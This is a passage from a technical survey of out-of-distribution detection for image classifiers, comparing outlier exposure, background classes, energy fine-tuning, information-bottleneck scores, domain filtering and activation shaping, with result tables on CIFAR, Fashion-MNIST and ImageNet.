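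A detector with a background class can instead use the largest probability among the ordinary classes as its score, which is the product p(in|x) × max p(y|x,in). In the clothing example, the product is 0.45 for the garment and 0.50 for the digit, so the order is still wrong. But the product separates the coins, which score about 1/K, from the chips, which score about zero.

Energy fine-tuning is the other alternative. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), who proposed it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, add two penalties to the cross-entropy loss:

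E_in[max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + E_out[max(0, m_out − E(x))²]

Here E(x) is the energy, and the margins m_in and m_out are constants with m_in below m_out. The penalties push the energy of ID inputs below m_in and that of outliers above m_out. For an input that could be either, the expected penalty is smallest at

E*(x) = p(in|x) m_in + (1 − p(in|x)) m_out

With margins of −20 and −5, the garment would have an energy of −18.5 and the digit −12.5, which ranks them correctly. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that this score is equivalent to p(in|x). They also show that the optimal class probabilities are still those of an ordinary classifier, so the penalties determine only the energy, which cross-entropy does not constrain. The loss uses the same energy as the detector, so energy fine-tuning is fully consistent except that it needs outliers in training.

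Liu and colleagues compared energy fine-tuning with Outlier Exposure using the same outliers, learning rate and batch size. Energy fine-tuning had a lower average FPR95 over six outlier sets, at 3.3% against 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and 47.6% against 58.1% on CIFAR-100. The two methods differ in both loss and score, so this gain can't be attributed to consistency alone. Even before fine-tuning, the energy score had a lower FPR95 on CIFAR-10 than the largest probability, at 33.0% against 51.0%.

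### What the mismatch costs in practice

In a closer comparison, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained Outlier Exposure and background-class networks with the same architecture, schedule and image augmentation, and with outliers from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs. The table gives FPR95, averaged over five runs for these two methods and taken from single runs for the ordinary classifier and energy fine-tuning. "All" is the mean over seven test sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100, none of which the networks saw in training.

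| Method and score | CIFAR-10: all | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100: all | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, largest probability | 53.0% | 47.9% | 60.4% | 67.6% | 75.5% | 80.6% |
| Outlier Exposure, largest probability | 15.5% | 11.4% | 54.4% | 35.2% | 45.3% | 83.5% |
| Background class, p(in\|x) | 19.2% | 3.9% | 73.0% | 31.1% | 11.9% | 93.9% |
| Background class, product | 16.0% | 8.5% | 55.4% | 35.5% | 40.1% | 83.4% |
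| Energy fine-tuning, energy | 18.6% | 10.4% | 65.6% | 35.9% | 39.5% | 92.8% |

Outlier Exposure is better than the p(in|x) score on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100. Bitterwolf and colleagues also averaged the results over five settings, which added a different outlier collection and a set of ImageNet animal photographs. The average FPR95 was 19.5% for Outlier Exposure, 19.3% for the background class with p(in|x) and 19.6% with the product, compared with 60.8% for an ordinary classifier. Training on outliers reduced FPR95 by about 41 percentage points, while the choice between these scores changed it by less than half a point.

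The mismatch does hurt detection where the theory applies. On held-out OpenImages pictures, which come from the same source as the training outliers, the CIFAR-10 networks had an FPR95 of 2.8% with Outlier Exposure and 0.05% with p(in|x). p(in|x) is therefore the better choice when a developer knows exactly which outliers to expect.

The averages also combine large differences in opposite directions. The p(in|x) score is much better on house numbers but much worse on near outliers, where it does worse than an ordinary classifier trained without outliers. A network can learn to tell CIFAR pictures from OpenImages pictures without learning much about which objects belong to the CIFAR classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn of an extreme case in which the two collections have been resized by different methods. The network then separates the training sets perfectly by that detail, which does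 not help it detect other outliers.

### Test outliers that differ from the training outliers

The score p(in|x) may not be optimal in practice, because test outliers may differ from the training outliers. Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that methods which train only on the value of a score need auxiliary data that represent the OOD distribution well. If the data do not, a different score may work better than p(in|x). The class probabilities p(y|x,in) come from the ID labels and do not depend on the choice of outliers. A score that includes them accepts an input only if it looks ID and clearly belongs to one class.

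Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this by using house numbers as the only training outliers for CIFAR networks. They trained a discriminator to separate ID inputs from outliers, and it shared all but its last layer with the classifier. On CIFAR-10 it detected house numbers perfectly, but its average AUROC on other outliers was only 0.585. Multiplying its output by the classifier's largest class probability raised the average to 0.902. On CIFAR-100 the same change raised it from 0.556 to 0.730.

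For the CIFAR-10 network with a background class, however, the product improved AUROC from 0.836 to 0.896 but worsened FPR95 from 54.3% to 63.0%. Bitterwolf and colleagues still recommend the product as the safest choice when the outliers are unknown, partly because Outlier Exposure's own score can fail, as in the coin example.

With better training outliers, the choice of score can matter very little. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of the CIFAR pictures, CIFAR-10 networks tested on CIFAR-100 had an FPR95 of 26.1% with Outlier Exposure, 24.8% with p(in|x) and 24.1% with the product. With OpenImages, the figures were 54.4%, 73.0% and 55.4%. The image augmentation also differed between the two experiments, so the outliers may not account for the whole improvement. 80 Million Tiny Images is no longer an option for new work because its creators withdrew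 it after other researchers found offensive images in it.

Outlier Exposure can still perform poorly with an unsuitable set of outliers, even when it uses class information. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with natural photographs as outliers and found that detection improved on most semantic-shift benchmarks, but not on MNIST digits. They attribute this failure to how different the digits are from natural images.

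### Conflict between outlier losses and classification

An outlier loss changes the weights that the classifier uses for its original task. In theory, this need not affect its decisions. The optimal predictor under Outlier Exposure shrinks the differences between class probabilities but keeps their order, and the optimal predictor under energy fine-tuning leaves the probabilities unchanged.

*Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) examines conflicts that can still arise in real training on the way to the optimum. For an outlier, the gradient of the uniform loss with respect to the logit of class j is proportional to q(j|x) − 1/K. If the network gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each, a training step lowers the first logit but raises the other nine, which makes the outlier look more like nine classes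 it does not belong to. The loss also moves the outlier's internal features towards the space between the classes, and on the way they can mix with the features of ID inputs.

Energy fine-tuning conflicts with cross-entropy on in-distribution inputs. For an image of a shirt, lowering the energy raises every logit, including the one for "coat", which cross-entropy lowers. Wu and colleagues analyse a version of the loss without margins. When the loss has margins, the energy term stops pushing the logits up once the image's energy is below m_in.

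Training with outliers mostly has a small effect on ordinary test accuracy, and the direction varies. Hendrycks and colleagues report that fine-tuning with outliers raised CIFAR-10 error from 5.16% to 5.27%, whereas training with them from the start lowered it to 4.26%. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, energy fine-tuning raised CIFAR-100 error from 24.0% to 24.6%. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments with OpenImages, however, energy fine-tuning lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 77.2% to 73.5%, while Outlier Exposure lowered it only to 77.1%.

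Some researchers have changed the loss to reduce the conflict. Wu and colleagues replace the last layer with a model that represents each class as a cluster, and push outliers away from the nearest cluster. Their method reached 96.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training. *AOE* (2026) keeps the original design but argues that uniform targets shrink the gap between ID and OOD scores too much. It therefore gives outliers softened targets, produced by raising the softmax temperature to a finite value, and proves that under certain conditions the best temperature shrinks the gap less than uniform targets do.

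Accuracy on clean test images can also understate the damage. When Li and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network on covariate shifts, which leave the correct label unchanged, Outlier Exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% compared with standard training.

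## Information that classification training discards

Outlier losses change a network's features, whereas a post-hoc score relies on the features that classification training produced. Those features may lack information that a detector needs.

The usual framework for studying this is the information bottleneck, a principle that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 2000. It describes a good representation Z of an input X as one that minimises

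L = I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

where Y is the class label. I(X;Z) measures how much the representation retains about the input, I(Z;Y) measures how much it reveals about the label, and the constant β sets the trade-off between them. For a classifier that separates trousers from shirts, the outline of the garment is worth its cost if β is large enough. The weave of the cloth adds to the cost and reveals nothing about the label.

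Minimising cross-entropy raises a lower bound on the second term, I(Z;Y), but doesn't penalise I(X;Z). A network trained this way may drop details that don't help it predict the label, but its loss doesn't force it to. The variational information bottleneck adds a trainable penalty on I(X;Z), called the rate.

### The data-processing inequality

Let O record whether an input is ID or OOD. If the network computes Z from X, and the detector computes its score S from Z alone, then

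I(O;S) ≤ I(O;Z) ≤ I(O;X)

This is the data-processing inequality. Each step of processing can lose information about O but cannot add any.

Suppose pictures have only two features, an outline (narrow or wide) and a texture (cloth or ink). The garments are all cloth, and half are narrow and half are wide. The digits are all ink, and 80% are narrow. The classifier needs only the outline to separate trousers from shirts, so its representation drops the texture. A pair of trousers and a handwritten 1 differ only in texture, so they have the same representation and get the same largest probability, energy and distance to the training data.

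In an even mixture of garments and digits, a full picture carries 1 bit about O because the texture determines O. The outline carries 0.07 bits. The best possible score computed from the representation ranks narrow pictures as more anomalous and has an AUROC of 0.65, whereas a detector with access to the texture would reach 1.

The inequality limits the best possible score on Z, but a particular score can fall well short of that limit, so one post-hoc score can still improve on another. The limit applies only to scores computed from Z alone. It does not cover ODIN, because ODIN's perturbation depends on the gradient with respect to the pixels, which can differ between two inputs with identical features. A score can also use intermediate layers, from before the network discards the information. *EOOD* (2025) builds an entropy-based score on the premise that information flows through a network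 differently for ID and OOD inputs.

### Domain feature collapse

The loss of information could be especially severe when all the training data come from one domain, such as satellite images or tissue samples. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that it is in *Domain Feature Collapse*. They define a function that assigns a domain to every input, and the same domain to all training inputs. The domain features X_d are the smallest set of features that determine the domain. The class features X_y are the smallest set sufficient for the label, and the definition requires the two sets to be independent. In the toy example, texture is the domain feature and outline is the class feature.

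A representation Z is sufficient if I(X;Y|Z) = 0, meaning the input contains no further information about the label once Z is known. Any sufficient representation that minimises the bottleneck loss has I(X_d;Z) = 0, by the theorem.

The proof assumes that Z is a deterministic function of X, that X consists of exactly two independent parts, X_d and X_y, and that X_y alone determines the label. It then runs as follows:

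1. Because Z is deterministic, I(X;Z) equals the entropy H(Z).
2. All sufficient representations have the same I(Z;Y), so only H(Z) distinguishes their losses.
3. A representation that uses only X_d reveals nothing about the label, so it is not sufficient.
4. A representation that uses both parts needs more bits than one that uses X_y alone, so the minimum uses X_y alone.

For example, if two garments are equally common, a representation of the outline takes 1 bit. Adding an independent yes-or-no detail raises this to 2 bits, but the representation still contains only 1 bit of information about the label.

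This result applies to an idealised optimum. Yang and colleagues accept that real networks may not compress fully, for instance because they have more parameters than they need.

The theorem also does not rule out detection, because I(X_d;Z) is an average over the training distribution. If every garment had exactly the same texture, I(X_d;Z) would be zero whether or not the network copied the texture into Z, and copying it would carry no penalty. The proof excludes this case by assuming that all its variables vary. But even if texture varies among garments, a network could ignore the difference between cotton and wool and still respond strongly to ink, with no change in its loss on garments. The theorem therefore shows only that the loss does not reward separating garments from digits.

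For partial collapse, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which converts a shortage of information into a minimum error rate. With two equally common domains it becomes

H_b(e) ≥ 1 − I(D;Z)

where D is the domain, e is the error rate in guessing it from Z, and H_b(e) is the entropy in bits of an event with probability e. In the toy example, 0.07 bits of information imply an error rate of at least 34%. The best rule, which calls every narrow picture a digit, has an error rate of 35%.

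By the inequality, good detection proves that the representation contains domain information, but poor detection does not prove that this information is absent, because the score may not capture it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments therefore do not prove I(X_d;Z) = 0.

### Domain filtering

They take the missing information from another network, DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels on a large and varied image collection. A domain filter measures the distance from an input's DINOv2 features to those of its 50th-nearest training image, and flags the input if the distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the training distances. Inputs that pass go to an ordinary detector, which uses the classifier's features. The filter wrongly rejects about 1% of ID inputs, whatever the second detector does.

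Yang and colleagues tested the filter on eleven single-domain datasets, including Fashion-MNIST. For each dataset, they held out a third of the classes as in-domain outliers and repeated the experiment with five random selections. The out-of-domain outliers included digits, house numbers, textures, photographs and chest X-rays. The table gives FPR95 for a ResNet-50 that they fine-tuned on each dataset from existing ImageNet weights. The averages exclude the dataset of rock photographs. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the class averages, relative to the spread of the training features.

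| Score | Average: held-out classes | Average: other domains | Colon tissue: other domains | Fashion-MNIST: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 61.8% | 38.9% | 53.0% | 19.7% |
| Energy | 65.3% | 41.4% | 70.7% | 15.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% | 13.2% | 14.9% |
| Domain filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
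| Nearest neighbours in DINOv2 features | 79.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The filter nearly eliminates errors on other domains but hardly affects the held-out classes. DINOv2 features alone perform even better on other domains but much worse on held-out classes, so the two sets of features complement each other.

Confidence scores can fail badly on inputs that look nothing like the training data. For a classifier of satellite images, using the largest class probability as the score gave an FPR95 of 41.3% on unseen types of land and 49.8% on other domains. The abstract of *Domain Feature Collapse* reports an FPR95 of 53% for a medical classifier tested on MNIST digits, but the paper's detailed results give 38.2% for the digits and 53.0% for the average over all eight outlier sets.

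The table also shows that the collapse was incomplete. The two distance scores, which use the classifier's internal features, detect other domains far better than the largest probability does. By the data-processing inequality, those features must still contain a good deal of domain information. Some of the failures come from the score rather than the features. ReAct, a detector that clips large feature values, accepted 41.0% of chest X-rays as colon tissue, which Yang and colleagues cite as evidence that collapse also affects nearby domains. With the largest probability as the score, the same network accepted only 3.3% of them.

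The best evidence that classification training removes domain information comes from fine-tuning DINOv2 on the single-domain labels. After fine-tuning, the average FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance in its features rose from 0.9% to 25.4% on other domains. On held-out classes, FPR95 improved from 79.7% to 61.9%. The network and the type of score were the same, so the training probably caused the change.

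The filter needs no outliers to set its threshold, but Yang and colleagues used TinyImageNet pictures to help choose other settings, such as the number of neighbours, and TinyImageNet was also one of the test sets. DINOv2's training data may also have included pictures much like the test outliers. Yang and colleagues checked for this with the chest X-rays and colon tissue, assuming that the model had seen neither. Its features still separated the two with an FPR95 of 0.1%.

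On the rock photographs, adding the filter to the nearest-neighbour detector reduced FPR95 only from 61.8% to 52.5%. The training set included unusual images, such as a marble countertop, which raised the distance threshold to 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue. Lowering the percentile from 99 to 98 cut FPR95 to 27.9% but also caused the detector to reject more ID inputs.

Compression can also help detection. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances* (2025) studies neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point. It finds that stronger collapse improves OOD detection but makes a network generalise less well to shifted data. Tighter clusters leave more empty space around them, which helps detection if OOD inputs fall in that space. In the toy example, the digits fall on the clusters, so tightening the clusters would not help.

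### OOD entropy regularisation

If training discards information that detection needs, the most direct fix is to change the training loss. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretical View for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, analyse classification in general and derive two harmful effects of its objective, which makes networks overconfident about the known classes and compresses information needed for detection.

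Hu and colleagues address both effects with OOD Entropy Regularization (OER). The method lowers confidence by adjusting a temperature coefficient and increases the mutual information between the features and potential OOD inputs. They report consistently better detection with no loss of classification accuracy.

Because OER acts while the network is learning its features, it can preserve information that no post-hoc score could recover. In the toy example, a representation that kept both the texture and the outline would carry 1 bit about O instead of 0.07. However, mutual information with potential OOD inputs depends on what those inputs are. If the potential outliers differed from garments only in outline, increasing this mutual information would not require the network to keep the texture.

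### Activation shaping from an assumed OOD distribution

A simpler approach keeps the network unchanged and tries to use the remaining information better. Activation shaping applies a function to each feature in the network's last internal layer before the classifier computes its logits, and the detector then usually scores the input by energy. For instance, ReAct with a ceiling of 2 caps the features 0.2, 1 and 5 to give 0.2, 1 and 2. Shaping cannot add information about O, but it can improve the ranking because energy is a fixed formula that uses the available information imperfectly.

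Researchers found most shaping functions by trial and error. Mondal, Jiang and Sundaramoorthi (2025), in *A Variational Information Theoretic Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive them from a loss. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend the work and test it more widely. Let Z be the original feature and T the shaped one, which may include random noise. The loss is

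L = −[D(p_out(t)‖p_in(t)) + D(p_in(t)‖p_out(t))] + α [I(Z;T) − β I(T;O)]

The first bracket contains the KL divergences in both directions between the ID and OOD distributions of T, so minimising the loss pushes the two distributions apart. The second is an information bottleneck with O in place of the class label. It favours a compressed feature that retains the information in Z about whether the input is OOD. The constant α sets the strength of the bottleneck.

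A one-dimensional case shows why the loss needs both parts. Suppose Z has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for ID inputs and 1 for OOD inputs, both normally distributed, and T is W × Z plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The divergence in either direction is

W² / (2(1 + W²))

The divergence for T rises from 0.25 nats at W = 1 to 0.45 at W = 3 and approaches 0.5, the divergence for Z, which is its upper bound under the data-processing inequality. Without the bottleneck, a larger W is always better, so no finite W is optimal. But the information that T retains about Z within each group also grows, from 0.35 to 1.15 nats, and the bottleneck's penalty on it makes the best W finite.

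For real features, Mondal and colleagues simplify the problem by treating features as independent and assuming that ID features are normally distributed. They then choose an OOD distribution and find the optimal T numerically. The shaping function is the average value of T for each z.

If OOD features also follow a normal distribution, the function rises for small values. For large values, it flattens when α is high, much like ReAct, and slopes downwards when α is low, like the existing method FS-OPT. If OOD features instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the function sets small values to zero, jumps, and rises before flattening or falling. Two other existing methods, VRA and ASH, also remove small values. The third choice applies an inverse Gaussian distribution to the distance from the ID mean, which makes OOD features likely wherever ID features are rare. Its shaping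 function is similar to the Laplace one.

These matches suggest which outliers each method suits, but they do not show that real outliers follow the corresponding distribution. The derivation also covers only the shaped features. Mondal and colleagues note that their theory does not yet explain the score, so it does not establish that energy is the right way to combine those features.

### The piecewise linear function and its results

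A piecewise linear function with three segments and seven adjustable parameters roughly fits all three families of curves. Mondal and colleagues propose using it when the OOD distribution is unknown. A developer tunes the parameters to minimise FPR95 on ID images and a set of validation outliers, so the choice of outliers replaces the explicit assumption about p_out.

The table compares FPR95 averaged over eight outlier sets. ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer, and ASH-S is the version of ASH that rescales the features it keeps.

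| Method | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 69.3% | 69.8% | 52.7% | 80.4% |
| Energy | 61.0% | 74.0% | 31.7% | 70.8% |
| ReAct | 42.3% | 73.8% | 82.0% | 77.0% |
| FS-OPT | 39.8% | 69.5% | 28.9% | 65.2% |
| VRA | 38.0% | 98.4% | 38.4% | 67.8% |
| ASH-S | 34.7% | 99.5% | 23.9% | 52.4% |
| Piecewise linear | 35.8% | 67.7% | 24.1% | 64.2% |

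ASH-S has a lower FPR95 than the new function on three of the four networks, though the margin is wide only on CIFAR-100. But ASH-S fails almost completely on the transformer. The new function's main advantage is that it works reasonably well on all four networks, although on the transformer it is only about two points better than using the largest probability as the score.

The ImageNet results suggest that the tuning outliers need not resemble the test outliers, since Mondal and colleagues tuned on images of pure noise and tested mostly on photographs. The CIFAR results are weaker evidence, because the tuning outliers came from iSUN, a collection of scene photographs that was also one of the eight test sets.

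The best shaping function still depends on the type of outlier. In a separate experiment, Mondal and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to ImageNet pictures and treated the results as OOD. With more noise, the best shaping function had a lower bottleneck term, meaning stronger compression. This agrees with the theory's explanation of why clipping helps with noisy outliers, although the researchers assumed a Laplace distribution when calculating the term.

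The 2026 extension also used OpenOOD, a standard benchmark suite. On ImageNet, the piecewise linear function had the highest average AUROC of the methods tested, at 0.890, compared with 0.887 for ASH, 0.840 for energy and 0.816 for the largest probability. Most of the gain over energy was on far outliers, where AUROC rose from 0.895 to 0.962. On near outliers it rose from 0.759 to 0.782. On CIFAR-100's near outliers it did not improve, at 0.808 compared with 0.809 for energy. The outliers used for tuning again came from collections that also supplied test images, as OpenOOD's protocol prescribes.

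Mondal and colleagues then applied the ImageNet detector, without retuning it, to covariate shifts such as corrupted, stylised and adversarially altered images. Its average AUROC of 0.712 was the second highest of 21 methods, behind 0.717 for the largest softmax probability with an adjusted temperature.

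## Coding cost in an information bottleneck

The variational information bottleneck (VIB), a training method from 2017, penalizes the amount of information needed to encode each training input's representation. A detector can use this amount, called the rate, to score new inputs.

A VIB classifier has three components:

- The encoder e(z|x) turns an input x into a probability distribution over codes z, usually a normal distribution. An ordinary network would return a single point.
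- The decoder q(y|z) predicts the class y from a code.
- The reference distribution m(z) is the same for all inputs and describes which codes are common. Developers either fix it in advance, often as a standard normal distribution, or learn it along with the two networks.

For a training picture of a shirt, the encoder computes the mean and spread of the code distribution, the network draws a random code from it, and the decoder predicts a class from that code. The loss for the picture is

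L = −E[ln q(shirt|z)] + β D(e(z|x)‖m(z))

The expectation is the usual cross-entropy, averaged over random codes. The divergence is the rate, and the constant β multiplies it, so a larger β means stronger compression. In the earlier information bottleneck formula, β multiplied I(Z;Y) instead, so increasing it had the opposite effect.

The average rate over the training inputs splits into two parts:

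average rate = I(X;Z) + D(e(z)‖m(z))

Here e(z) is the average of the training inputs' code distributions, and I(X;Z) is the information that the codes retain about the inputs. The divergence D(e(z)‖m(z)) measures how much the reference distribution m(z) differs from e(z). This divergence is never negative, so the average rate is an upper bound on I(X;Z), and the best possible reference distribution is e(z).

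At inference, the detector runs the encoder on a new picture and computes the rate by the same formula as in training, without needing a label, outliers or other test inputs. The rate is therefore fully consistent between training and inference, unlike the confidence scores of an ordinary classifier.

### The rate of a single input

With one-dimensional codes and a standard normal reference distribution, an encoding with mean μ and standard deviation σ has the rate

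D = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats

Suppose the encoder gives a garment a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its rate is ½(0.25 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) = 0.44 nats. A digit with the same standard deviation and a mean of 4 has a rate of 8.32 nats, so any threshold between the two rates flags the digit and accepts the garment.

Precision also adds to the coding cost. An encoding with mean 0 and deviation 0.05 has a coding cost of 2.50 nats, because it specifies the code much more exactly than the reference distribution does. One with mean 0 and deviation 1 is identical to the reference distribution, so its coding cost is zero, but it gives the decoder no information about the picture.

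An encoding that matches the reference distribution has a rate of zero, which is a potential problem for detection. If the encoder detects no garment features in a digit and returns something close to the reference distribution, the digit gets the lowest rate of all. As with a density model, nothing in the loss prevents this, so the method depends on the encoder mapping out-of-distribution inputs away from where it maps garments.

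The rate avoids one weakness of density scores, their dependence on the choice of coordinates. Stretching the code space changes e(z|x) and m(z) by the same factor, so the rate stays the same.

The choice of reference distribution can determine whether the score works. Suppose the encoder represents trousers and shirts as normal distributions with means of −3 and 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Under a standard normal reference distribution, each garment has a coding cost of 4.82 nats. A digit encoded with mean 0 and the same standard deviation has a coding cost of only 0.32 nats, so it appears more typical than any garment. If the reference distribution is an even mixture of the two garment distributions, the coding cost is 0.69 nats for each garment and about 13.9 nats for the digit.

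### Fashion-MNIST against digits, noise and flipped garments

In *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018) tested the rate on the clothing classifier. Their codes had only three dimensions, and the reference distribution was a learned mixture of 200 normal distributions. For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier with the same type of network. Its accuracy was 92.9%, and the VIB's was 92.8%.

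The four sets of outliers were uniform noise, MNIST digits, garment pictures flipped horizontally, and garment pictures flipped vertically. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC. The second column gives results for the ordinary classifier with its softmax temperature raised to 100 at test time, as in ODIN, but without ODIN's perturbation of the input.

| Outliers | Ordinary classifier, entropy | Ordinary classifier at T = 100, entropy | VIB, entropy | VIB, rate |
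|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 79.5%, 0.873 | 0.6%, 0.992 | 43.8%, 0.908 | 9.6%, 0.976 |
| MNIST digits | 78.4%, 0.732 | 41.9%, 0.889 | 63.3%, 0.832 | 27.3%, 0.927 |
| Horizontal flips | 86.7%, 0.660 | 77.1%, 0.678 | 81.1%, 0.657 | 73.0%, 0.687 |
| Vertical flips | 64.5%, 0.856 | 38.5%, 0.921 | 45.0%, 0.864 | 34.4%, 0.897 |

On digits, bottleneck training alone reduced the FPR95 of the entropy score from 78.4% to 63.3%. Scoring inputs by the same network's rate instead of its entropy reduced it to 27.3%. The rate also outperformed that network's entropy on the other three sets, by both measures.

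The advantage over the temperature baseline is much smaller. Raising the temperature was clearly better on uniform noise. On vertical flips, it gave a higher AUROC, but the rate had a lower FPR95. The baseline is also easier to apply because it works on an existing classifier without retraining. Alemi and colleagues add that a higher temperature substantially improved the VIB's own entropy score.

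The results on horizontal flips are weak partly because a mirrored image can still look ordinary, as a T-shirt does. The rate rose markedly only for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, which nearly all point the same way in Fashion-MNIST.

Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.089 on the same pair, digits against garments. A density model of the pixels and a VIB both score inputs by a coding cost that their training minimised, so consistency can't explain why the density model fails and the VIB reaches 0.927. A more likely explanation is that the density model has to encode every pixel, while the VIB encodes only a few numbers that help identify the garment.

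### Unusual garments and misclassified garments

Alemi and colleagues also asked how well each score identifies the garments that a classifier gets wrong. Here entropy was clearly better than the rate:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, entropy | 45.3% | 0.913 |
| Ordinary classifier at T = 100, entropy | 83.0% | 0.747 |
| VIB, entropy | 44.8% | 0.912 |
| VIB, rate | 63.1% | 0.847 |

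Raising the temperature greatly improved outlier detection but made error detection much worse. This agrees with Li and colleagues' argument that uncertainty about the class differs from unfamiliarity of the input.

The VIB classified one picture as a handbag with high confidence but gave it a high rate, apparently because its handle was unusually long. Other pictures had low rates and high entropy because they clearly showed clothing but could belong to either of two classes. An ordinary classifier's entropy can't distinguish these two situations.

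The rate can also be high for unusual inputs that are in distribution. Using a version of the model with two-dimensional codes, Alemi and colleagues examined the ten images with the highest rates in a mixture of normal and vertically flipped garments. Only five were flipped. Two of the others showed two pairs of trousers, and the network had classified them correctly.

They also tried a score that combines the density of the code under the reference distribution with the class probability. It did worse than the rate on all four outlier sets, by both AUROC and FPR95. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend multiplying these two kinds of evidence when the outliers are unknown, but this result shows that the product is not always the safer choice. However, Bitterwolf's version used a discriminator trained on outliers.

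### Too much compression

This method is particularly at risk of losing information needed to detect out-of-distribution inputs, because the loss penalises the encoding for retaining information. The rate depends only on the encoding, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot recover information that the encoding discards.

*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) compared VIB networks trained on Fashion-MNIST with different strengths of compression. The networks used four-dimensional codes and a learned mixture of 240 normal distributions as the reference. In the notation used here, β was about 0.02 for the lightly compressed network and 0.5 for the strongly compressed one. When the rate was used to detect uniform noise, the AUROC fell from 1.000 with light compression to 0.571 with strong compression, which is little better than chance. An ordinary classifier's entropy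 achieved 0.935 on the same task.

Fischer concludes that having the rate does not guarantee good detection. The strongly compressed network was also noticeably less accurate, so it had lost information about the classes. Fischer infers that detection suffers when a network retains less information than the classes require, but may not suffer when it retains more. The effect depended on the type of outlier, since the same network detected adversarially altered images with an AUROC of 0.987.

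Fischer's results for digits and flipped garments are harder to interpret. For the strongly compressed network, the paper reports an FPR95 of 12.3% and an AUROC of 0.667 on digits. These figures cannot both be right. A threshold that accepts 95% of garments and rejects 87.7% of digits correctly orders at least 0.95 × 0.877 = 83% of garment–digit pairs, so the AUROC would have to be at least 0.83. The figures for uniform noise do not have this problem.

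Fischer's own method, the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), uses different quantities for the detection score and the training loss. The loss penalises each code z relative to a reference distribution for the input's class, b(z|y). A detector can't compute this penalty for a new input because it doesn't know the class. Fischer therefore fitted a reference distribution shared by all classes, m(z), alongside the network and used it to compute the ordinary rate. He trained m(z) with a separate optimiser so that it didn't affect the encoder.

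A CEB network compressed as much as the strongly compressed VIB detected uniform noise perfectly when scored by its rate. Both networks retained about 2.3 nats of information, just enough to identify one of ten equally common classes. The rate did not work as a score for the VIB, even though only the VIB's loss included it. On this test at least, what the encoder learned mattered more than optimising the score directly.

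### A codebook in place of a single reference distribution

A single reference distribution has to cover the encodings of every class. *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a codebook, a small set of reference distributions called centroids. The paper's method, the Distance Aware Bottleneck (DAB), measures how far an input's encoding is from the centroids.

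Let D_κ(x) be the KL divergence from the encoding of x to centroid κ, and let π(κ) be the share of training inputs assigned to that centroid. DAB assigns an input to the centroids with probabilities

π(κ|x) ∝ π(κ) exp(−α D_κ(x))

and scores it by its expected distance:

S(x) = Σ_κ π(κ|x) D_κ(x)

A high α assigns each input almost entirely to its nearest centroid. The training loss is the cross-entropy plus αβ times the expected distance to the centroids, plus β times the mutual information between inputs and their assigned centroids. The mutual information term discourages assignments that are more specific than necessary. With one centroid, the method is the ordinary VIB.

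Training alternates between four updates:

1. Adjust the encoder and decoder by a gradient step, with the codebook fixed.
2. Recompute the assignment probabilities of the training inputs.
3. Move the centroids closer to the encodings assigned to them.
4. Recompute each centroid's share of the training inputs.

Suppose the earlier example has one centroid at −3 for trousers and one at 3 for shirts, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A typical pair of trousers is at distance 0 from its own centroid and 72 from the other, while the digit at 0 is at distance 18 from both. With α = 1, the trousers score almost 0 and the digit scores 18. With α = 0.01, the trousers have a 33% chance of being assigned to the wrong centroid and score 23.6, so the detector ranks them as more anomalous than the digit, which still scores 18.

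Apostolopoulou and colleagues found a similar effect in real networks. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on CIFAR-100, AUROC was 0.756 at α = 0.1, 0.922 at α = 1 and 0.923 at α = 10. But α also changes the weight of the distance in the training loss, so their test doesn't isolate the effect of the assignments.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Apostolopoulou and colleagues trained all their CIFAR-10 detectors on the same type of network and averaged the results over ten runs. DAB and the VIBs used eight-dimensional codes. No method used outliers for training or tuning. The table gives AUROC for SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (near outliers).

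| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.956 | 0.892 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.970 | 0.916 |
| VIB, mixture of ten normal distributions | 0.715 | 0.663 |
| VIB, one normal distribution | 0.906 | 0.746 |
| DAB, five centroids | 0.968 | 0.912 |
| DAB, ten centroids | 0.986 | 0.922 |

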